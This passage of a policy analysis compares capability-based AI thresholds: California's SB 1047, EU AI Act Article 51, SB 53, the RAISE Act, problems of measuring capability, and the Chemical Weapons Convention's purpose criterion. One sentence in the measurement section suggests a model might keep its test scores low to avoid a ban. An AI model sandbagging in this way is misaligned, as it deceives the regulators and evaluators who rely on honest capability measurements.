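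The committee also questioned the bill's clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. The bill did not assign that decision to anyone. This mattered to developers because they had to classify their own models, and a senior company officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

### The limited duty exemption

The bill also allowed developers to claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model before training it. To do so, a developer had to determine that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a suitable comparison model and would have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be one outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had the exemption. Developers who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith remained compliant if they reported the error within 30 days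 of finishing training and took the model out of operation until it met the full duties.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the bill's later amendments, argues that the equivalence clause did not need to be narrow because of the exemption. The clause would cover more and more models as the 2024 level of ability became ordinary, but a developer behind the leaders could point to a stronger model that had proved harmless. This is largely right, but the clause covered models because they were strong, so few of them would have been weaker than a model outside the bill. Most would have needed to be compared with a stronger model that already had the exemption, and the first such model would probably have had to qualify through testing after training.

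The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because developers had to rule out a model's dangers before training it but could test the model only by training it. The Senate committee answered that a developer without the exemption could still train the model if it took the precautions. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), calls the exemption's timing confusing. The committee also reasoned that if models above a threshold are inherently risky, freeing some of them from every duty makes little sense.

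### A price in place of a comparison

By then the bill no longer contained the equivalence clause. The version of June 5, 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that Wiener defended the narrower bill as one that concentrated on well-resourced developers. The new test was much easier to apply, because a company knows roughly what its computation costs. It also made it hard to argue that the bill threatened universities and small firms.

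After the change, the law's compute threshold would rise over time instead of falling. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million that July, so the two conditions started out roughly equal. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate of $70 million, at which $100 million would already buy 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP. Cheaper chips would raise the threshold further. If prices fell by a quarter each year and r were 3, the dollar condition would begin to apply at 2.4 x 10^26 FLOP after three years. The deleted clause would have begun to apply at 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP, 64 times lower.

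Mowshowitz conceded that the loss might matter little in practice, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. A developer who spent less would usually be behind the leaders and could have claimed the exemption anyway. This argument holds only as long as the dangerous models are also the expensive ones.

The Assembly committee accepted that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause critical harm. Its amendments therefore gave a new state body the power to change the FLOP figures from 2027, but not the $100 million condition. A later version kept this division, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. If a model that cost $50 million to train had proved dangerous, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover it.

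Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The deleted clause would have partly met this objection, because it would have covered a smaller model with strong general performance, though probably not a specialised one. Newsom did not ask for the clause to be restored. It would not have addressed another of his objections, that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

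### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates providers, the companies that put AI on the European market. It gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 determines which models those are.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the class. One is by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials may establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools, but the Act presumes it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to Recital 112, in the copy kept by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider should then notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

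Article 52 lets providers contest the presumption by submitting evidence, with their notification, that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk although it meets the threshold. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The other route is the equivalent-capability clause. The Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a high-impact model, even if its training took far less than 10^25 FLOP. In doing so it must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, which are:

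- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
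- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria, and some of them concern a model's users rather than its capability. A mediocre model could therefore qualify mainly because many businesses depend on it. This makes sense in a law about risks to a market and its consumers, but a treaty drafter who copied the annex would want to leave out the criteria about users.

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must state the facts and its reasons, and the AI Office may then investigate. A provider whose model the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after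 six months, but only on detailed, objective and new grounds.

This procedure avoids the main complaint against California's clause, because no company has to work out for itself whether its model is equivalent to another. A provider below 10^25 FLOP can usually wait until the Commission contacts it. The disadvantage is that an efficient model may be in wide use before anyone reviews it.

Article 51 also combines a comparison with the most advanced models, which changes as they improve, with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the two increasingly cover different models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within months. They can hardly all be among the most advanced in the world. The presumption therefore covers a growing number of models that don't fit the definition, and their providers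 must argue that they should be excluded. A frontier model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is covered only by an individual decision. For the new model in Case A, at 6 x 10^23 FLOP, that decision would depend on whether the older model still ranked among the best, or on how many people used the new one.

### Use of the designation power

The Commission does not appear to have used the equivalence route yet. Its July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), describes the new enforcement powers and the scientific panel but names no designated model. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only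 on June 1, 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so no panel existed to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

Activity has picked up since. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24. The panel held a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and its second regular meeting on November 23.

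EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the package postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The Commission can itself change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation called a delegated act. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but as of April it had made no commitment.

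### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that contains no equivalent-capability clause. The July version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) analyses, defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The state's Attorney General could update the definition, with a preference for tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, both of which would be hard with an equivalence test.

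Under the July text, if the Attorney General found that developers well behind the frontier could create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal, but he could not add them to the definition himself. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 kept the figure of 10^26 FLOP.

New York's RAISE Act came a little closer to an equivalence test. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

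This addresses one gap in a FLOP count, which misses the ability a small model can inherit from a large one. But the trigger is the model's ancestry. A treaty with this wording could cover the model in Case A if the developer had distilled it from the older model, but would not if the developer had reached the same scores through better methods of its own.

### Triggering a duty or triggering a ban

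In all these laws, classifying a model mainly triggers duties. Providers under the AI Act must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The treaty drafts forbid training above their caps, so the same vague clause would cost a developer much more. Suppose a developer sees a one in five chance that officials will call its planned model equivalent to a forbidden one. If that decision would require extra tests costing 1% of the project's budget, the expected loss is 0.2% of the budget. If it would force the developer to abandon the project after spending the whole budget, the expected loss is 20%, and a cautious developer may give up a harmless project to avoid it.

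California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act both use a broad test to decide whom the authorities examine, but their harshest measures require a separate, narrower finding about the individual model. After the June amendments, SB 1047 would have prohibited using or releasing a covered model only if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. Wilson Sonsini notes that under the AI Act, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases.

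A treaty could be built the same way. If a model would probably have equivalent capability, its developer would have to report the training run, admit inspectors and pause if they asked. The ban would apply only after a finding of danger. MIRI's pause order already works somewhat like this for runs above 10^22 FLOP. California and the EU can wait to examine a finished model because a company can withdraw a product from the market. A treaty cannot rely on withdrawal, given Barnett's point about surviving copies. The developer's duties would therefore have to begin before training, when equivalence can only be predicted, and continue through tests of the unfinished model.

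Such a design would also make the developer's knowledge less important. Inspectors would not have to prove that the surprised developer in Case A had foreseen anything before requiring it to stop and hand over the model for testing. They would need much better evidence of what it knew before punishing it or accusing its government of a breach.

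## Whether capability can be measured well enough to carry a ban

A treaty that bans models for what they can do needs a way to measine what a given model can do, and the main argument against such a ban is that nobody can measure this well enough. The measure has to meet four requirements. It must be valid, so that a higher score goes with more of the ability the treaty restricts. It must be stable, so that an unchanged model does not pass in March and fail in September. It should be hard for a government that dislikes the result to dispute. And it must give a result before training, or at least before the finished model can spread. Drafters keep returning to FLOP counts because they are fairly strong on the last three requirements, though weak on validity.

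### Forecasts before training

In the notes to their draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, MIRI's drafters say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

For ordinary benchmarks this is now too pessimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and looked for a formula that links computation directly to test scores. Let Q be the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and let C be the training computation. They found that

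-log Q = A / C^α

fits well, with separate values of A and α for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 x 10^21 FLOP and then predicted the scores of models that took up to 6.7 times as much. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The best result was 0.5 points, on a science quiz, and the worst was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

An error of two points would be tolerable in many legal settings, but the largest model tested used only about 4 x 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of MIRI's cap. To stay within the tested ratio, the developer in Case A would need a trial run of about 9 x 10^22 FLOP before its main run of 6 x 10^23. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast across a wider gap in computation, predicting GPT-4's average performance on a set of coding problems from models that used a thousandth as much, although individual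 problems did not always follow the trend.

A more serious limit is that Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that already scored at least five points above chance. The formula can therefore predict how an ability grows once it is visible, but not when it will appear. An inspector would most want to foresee a dangerous skill that is absent from every small trial model.

Other researchers are less confident even about visible abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Krajewski and colleagues reply that the usual method accumulates errors from two steps, because it first predicts an intermediate quantity, such as loss, and then uses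 that to predict the score. Their own results support this, but they used only two mixtures of training data and a standard design. A developer looking for ways to do more under a cap would keep changing both the data and the design.

Recent work might let inspectors judge equivalence without predicting abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, including those that nobody could have predicted. If a developer trained a new design on the reference model's data, an inspector could then establish equivalence by comparing the two models' losses. But this works only if the data are the same, and Patel and Han traced most of the recent efficiency gains to better data. Predicting the loss also takes many training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could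 see no scaling law in small models when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Even then, they warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

### Forecasts during training

Inspectors have more to go on once a run has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and statistical forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, with the settings and code where available, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. They scored each forecaster's skill on a scale where 0 matches simply repeating the last observed value and 1 is a perfect forecast. The best score on loss curves was 0.66, meaning a typical error about a third as large as that from repeating the last value. On reinforcement learning rewards, the best score was 0.43. No method reliably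 predicted which runs would fail.

The forecaster's error on loss curves fell by 39% when it had related runs to draw on. This would favour a treaty body, which under MIRI's draft would collect training code and checkpoints from every reported run and could build a library that no single company has. In Case A, though, a fifth of the run is already 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP, and the forecaster would predict a loss or a reward, not what the finished model could do. Inspectors would learn more by testing the checkpoints directly, but they would still have to work out which tests to use.

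### One scale from many tests

The best-developed general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, so the method works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that have taken several. It then fits one curve per benchmark. If a model has capability c, and a benchmark has difficulty d and steepness s, the expected score is

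1 / (1 + e^(-s(c - d))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model at 150 on the index should score 50%, and a model at 155 should score 73%. The same five points make much less difference near the top, where a model at 165 scores 95% and one at 170 scores 98%. A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best match all the known scores at once.

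Epoch AI's capability scale uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside it at the top.

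Epoch AI gives the earlier Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the recent pace. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, a gap well inside the margin of error. Fable 5 is also ahead in Epoch's data on the frontier's trend, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points in Epoch's data on how long each leader lasted.

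A model's score can also change when the model itself has not. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so one company's new test scores can shift another company's rating. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists it at 166. Two points hardly matter in a chart of progress, but a developer whose model they pushed over a legal limit would go to arbitration. The parties could freeze the benchmarks and the fit on the day they sign. That would make the index stable, but the tests would go out of date and developers would have a fixed target to train for.

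### What a few points mean

Three models from the first half of 2026 scored within five points of one another on the index. Import AI (2026) reports much larger differences on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish.

| Model | Epoch index (90% interval) | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8) | 8.3% |
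| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | 16.1% |

The score intervals of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 overlap, yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects. Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 but completed more projects. A treaty that defined equivalence as "within five points" would treat all three models as equivalent.

Meta's Llama models show roughly how the index score rises with computation, because Meta trained the different sizes within a generation on about the same amount of text, so computation grew in proportion to size. The score rises by 15 points from the smallest Llama 2 to the largest, which used ten times the computation. Across the three sizes of Llama 3.1, it rises by about 8 points for each tenfold increase. The intervals around these scores are wide, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that the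 index can usually distinguish a model from one trained with the same recipe and ten times the computation. Doubling the computation would add only 2 to 5 points, a difference the index can easily miss.

Models trained in different ways can get nearly equal scores with very different amounts of computation. Epoch gives Grok 4, released in July 2025, a score of 147.1 and estimates that its training took 5 x 10^26 FLOP, a figure it marks as speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, scores 146.6 and took about 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than a hundredth as much computation as Grok 4.

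### Whether the score tracks the danger

A general index may be the wrong measure for a ban aimed at particular harms. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. General models also have different strengths that a single number does not show. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but below it in software engineering (164 to 167). *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the scale with four separate skills to address this kind of problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) presents another composite, built around fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but rates it poorly at software engineering.

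High scores don't guarantee useful work either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested the leading models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two averaged 65% on the marking scheme. They fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, and so did the newer pair at the top of the index when tested later. The three researchers point out that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. A ban based on benchmark scores would tend to rest on an overestimate of what models can do in practice, an error some drafters would gladly accept for dangerous abilities.

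METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. A diplomat could understand "models that can do a month of expert work" more easily than "models above 180". When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. That conversion may have drifted since, but it implies that the interval around Fable 5's score covers a factor of about 2.4, for example from five hours to twelve. The time horizon therefore makes a ban's threshold easier to explain but not much more precise. Extending the scale also becomes expensive, because each doubling requires experts to spend twice as long on the tasks that set it. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so a long horizon is weak evidence of skill in a biology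 laboratory.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test directly for skills such as finding weaknesses in computer networks or helping someone to make a pathogen, rather than inferring them from general ability. Epoch now publishes a separate cyber index, which includes benchmarks that its general index leaves out. Mantell and Stewart use it to report that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, scores about the same as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A treaty could use a measurement like that. But evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and for the worst ones they have to use substitute tasks, since nobody will let a model try to release a real pathogen. A low score may then reflect a badly chosen task rather than a lack of dangerous capability.

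### Saturated tests and wrong answers

A benchmark works best on models whose ability is close to the difficulty of its questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off. A thousand questions of similar difficulty distinguish models precisely over a narrow range of ability, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range less precisely.

Models can move through a benchmark's useful range very quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early in 2026. If a treaty clause had named this test, the scores would have been informative for only a few months. Composite indices reduce the problem by adding harder tests, but somebody has to keep writing them, and the treaty's parties would have to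 approve them.

Several popular benchmarks also contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, according to Krajewski and colleagues, who offer a version of their formula in which even a perfect model scores below 100%.

Such errors matter more as scores approach 100%. If 5% of the answers were wrong on the invented benchmark with difficulty 150 and steepness 0.2, a model that is right on 98% of the questions would score about 93%. That score alone would place the model at 163, when its true position is between 169 and 170. The error is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models, and it favours the developer by making the model look less capable. Averaging over many tests in an index reduces the error, but mistakes are common enough that a government could usually find some to object to. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight benchmarks Epoch's reviewers had recently examined,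 one was verified and three were flawed, while too little had been disclosed about the other four to reach a verdict.

### Capability depends on the budget

A model's capability depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to find out the most a model can do, so tests do not measure a fixed quantity.

The simplest way to get more from a fixed model is to let it try again. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts help whenever the user can recognise a success, as an attacker can when a break-in works. Real attempts are not independent, but Krajewski and colleagues found that success on coding problems rises in a regular way with the number of attempts, and rises faster for models trained with more computation. Two models that score the same with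 one attempt per problem may therefore score very differently with a hundred.

Further training can increase capability more. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Less than four weeks later it released R1, made by training the same base model to reason at length. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, a difference equal to nearly six months of progress at the frontier. This fits Heim and Koessler's high estimate of the gains from post-training enhancements. An inspector who had cleared V3 on its test results in December would have had to reassess it in January.

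Extra computation at run time sometimes adds little to a model's score on the index. OpenAI's Pro models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 spend more computation on each answer than the standard versions, but score only 0.3 to 3.0 points higher. Epoch tested the standard versions at high effort too, so this comparison does not measure the gain from low effort to high. The index does not show that gain either, because it gives each model a single score. Epoch's data list GPT-5.5 at 158.6 for both its lowest and its highest reasoning effort.

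Evaluators have not agreed on how much effort a capability test requires. In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz discusses a complaint by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that safety evaluations fail to account for computation at run time. Mowshowitz's own rule is to keep adding run-time computation, with the best available tools, until adding more stops helping much. This rule is sensible for safety but awkward for law, because the richest evaluator would get the highest score and a thorough test could become so expensive that only a few governments can afford it.

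Evaluators must also decide which system they are testing. Fable 5's safeguards blocked some questions in ordinary benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some testers tried to score the model alone, while others scored the product as customers would use it, including refusals and any switch to an older model. On one composite of ten tests, the older model took over on roughly 8% of tasks. For a consumer law, the product is probably the right thing to test, but treaty drafters have to consider that a thief could copy the weights (the trained model's parameters) and run them without the safeguards.

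Capability depends on the whole system and its budget, not only on the model's weights. A workable clause would have to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, and how much spending per task and further training are allowed. The budget would also need to be revised, since falling prices let the same money buy more computation each year, and a stored model could cross the line without being changed. When a high score would trigger a ban, the model or its developer may also have reason to keep the score low.

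### A coarse line and Case A

Defenders of a capability ban can answer that most of this precision is unnecessary. If the treaty sets its threshold far above the capability of every ordinary model, a measurement error of five points will almost never change whether a model is banned.

GPT-4 and Phi-4 resemble Case A closely enough to test this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 8.4 x 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap. This count leaves out the larger model that Microsoft used to write some of the training text. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 126.2 (interval 120.8 to 130.1) and Phi-4 at 131.0 (interval 125.3 to 132.4).

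If the clause bans anything as good as GPT-4, Phi-4 probably falls under it, but the two models' intervals overlap and Microsoft could contest the finding. The case is much clearer if the reference is what 10^24 FLOP could produce in 2023. Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, took about the same computation as Phi-4 and scores 113.6, with an interval that ends at 117.5. Phi-4's interval begins nearly eight points above that, so even a coarse measure can show that Phi-4 is far more capable than what the cap allowed in 2023.

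But this line is far from the empty range of scores that the reply assumed. Every model in Epoch's table from January 2025 to July 2026 scores above 127, including small ones that run on a single good computer. A ban set at Llama 2's level would forbid nearly all of them, and even if existing models were exempt, no one could build new ones that were equally capable.

If the parties instead draw the line at 190, it would sit 16 points above the record of November 2026, more than a year away at the recent pace. No current model would come close, and nobody would need to argue over two points. Phi-4 would be lawful by a margin of nearly 60 points, and so would the model in Case A if it matched a system of GPT-4's generation. That may be the right outcome for a treaty directed only at superintelligence, since the world has lived with GPT-4 for years. But if the parties want the compute cap to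 keep its original strength, the clause would have no effect until very late.

A line set far above today's models is also hard to measure. Epoch infers a test's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken it, so a test that every model fails provides almost no information about how hard it is. Inspectors could confidently say that today's models are below 190, but they would learn which tasks mark that line only as models approached it. Models took months to make that approach on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

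## The purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention

A purpose criterion can apply before training begins, because the developer already has an aim, whereas an equivalent-capability clause must wait for test results. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), has used a purpose criterion since it came into force in 1997. Several poisonings since then have involved chemicals that its lists did not cover.

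### How Article II works

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". These two conditions form the general purpose criterion. The quotations are from the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections.

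The definition of a toxic chemical is very wide. It takes in any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it came from or how anyone made it. Article II then lists four kinds of permitted purpose:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, if the work relates directly to it;
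- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not use toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on an arms control blog, stresses that prohibition is the default. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for one of the four permitted purposes. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb.

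The words about types and quantities make the criterion usable because they let inspectors check a stockpile against its stated purpose without having to judge anyone's intentions. Suppose a defence laboratory says it holds a nerve agent to test gas masks. Inspectors can work out from the amount a mask test uses that a few grams fit that explanation and half a tonne does not. The type of chemical matters in the same way. A company that says it makes pesticides would need to explain why its product is one that no farmer could use.

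A toxic chemical is lawful only if it is held for a permitted purpose and in an amount consistent with that purpose. Even a gram is a chemical weapon if it is intended for hostile use, and if the amount is excessive, the whole stock is unlawful even if its owner means no harm.

Article II applies a related test to factories. A plant can count as a chemical weapons production facility if it makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and that has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. An official can apply this test by looking at output and markets, without establishing the owner's intent.

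Quantities are much less revealing when an attack needs only a little of the chemical. Marc-Michael Blum notes in his chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) that a state can easily hide the few grams or kilograms needed for assassination or sabotage. A programme for war is harder to hide because it also needs munitions, storage and trained troops. The test therefore works best against large stockpiles, which the negotiators had most in mind.

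### The wording of the biological convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar clause but does not mention intention. Article I, in the copy hosted by the non-profit NTI, bars parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes.

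The two treaties treat most cases alike. A vaccine laboratory with a small, suitable stock complies with both, and a laboratory with tonnes of anthrax breaches both. They differ when a state holds a justifiable amount for a hostile purpose. The chemical treaty classes that stock as a weapon, if the purpose can be proved. The quoted words of the biological treaty arguably allow it, although the same article separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

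Inspectors can apply "justification" more easily than "intended", because it requires them to compare a stock with its uses. But the biological convention has no inspectorate to do this. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for years, which the wording was adequate to condemn but did little to expose.

### Criterion and schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the purpose criterion to determine what is forbidden, but its inspectors also need to know where to go. The treaty therefore includes three schedules of chemicals and families of chemicals, which determine what governments routinely declare and the OPCW routinely inspects. The annex containing the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

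| Category | What it contains | Routine control |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their precursors | Small amounts only, under the strictest declaration and inspection rules |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon chemicals and precursors with some commercial use | Declarations, inspections and limits on trade |
| Schedule 3 | Weapon chemicals and precursors that industry uses widely | Declarations and inspections suited to large-scale industry |
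| Certain unlisted organic chemicals | Ordinary products of the chemical industry | Reports from plants that make more than set amounts |
| Other unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine | Anything else that is toxic | None; only the criterion applies |

The lists have to leave out some chemicals, such as chlorine, that are made in quantities no inspectorate could track. The Trench puts world chlorine production at more than 55 million tonnes a year. The purpose criterion still covers a single stolen tonne, but nobody has a routine duty to notice that it is missing.

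The schedules also include quantity thresholds that exempt small users from reporting. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that a laboratory does not have to declare Schedule 1 chemicals if it makes less than 100 grams of them in total per year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The exemption covers only reporting, so chemicals made to poison someone would still be a chemical weapon, even below 100 grams.

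A similar division is attractive for AI because a compute cap with reporting duties could serve as the schedule and identify sites for inspection, while a purpose criterion covered the rest. Most comparisons with the convention in the AI literature concern its institutions rather than this division. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, presents the convention and the OPCW as a model that works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use and production is easy to hide, but the Novichok cases only partly support this claim.

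### Novichok before and after listing

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of poison. The treaty's original schedules therefore did not list them.

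The absence of Novichoks from the convention's schedules of chemicals left no gap in the prohibition. Pearson (2002), reporting on a workshop of government and outside experts in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, wrote that it was incorrect to see a gap, because the schedules could never have been complete. He also warned of a trend towards reading the treaty more narrowly, and argued that every member state needs a national law containing the purpose criterion. A country that copied only the schedules into its law could become a safe place to make unlisted chemical weapons.

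On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That June, two people in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle containing the same nerve agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The convention's purpose criterion covered both incidents without an amendment.

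Listing the agents took 27 months. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of chemicals in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposals a month later. The parties adopted the joint proposal and most of the Russian one in November 2019, and the new entries took effect on June 7, 2020. From then on, governments had to declare work with the listed agents and accept inspections, but they did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

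The sponsors of the joint proposal tried to make their entries wide enough to cover relatives of the Salisbury poison. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), shows how wide. Each family has four positions at which the molecule can vary, and a simple carbon chain of up to ten atoms can take 879 forms. Two of the positions can also hold a lone hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options each. The other two are interchangeable, so they allow 879 x 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. Multiplying gives

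880 x 880 x 386,760 ≈ 3 x 10^11

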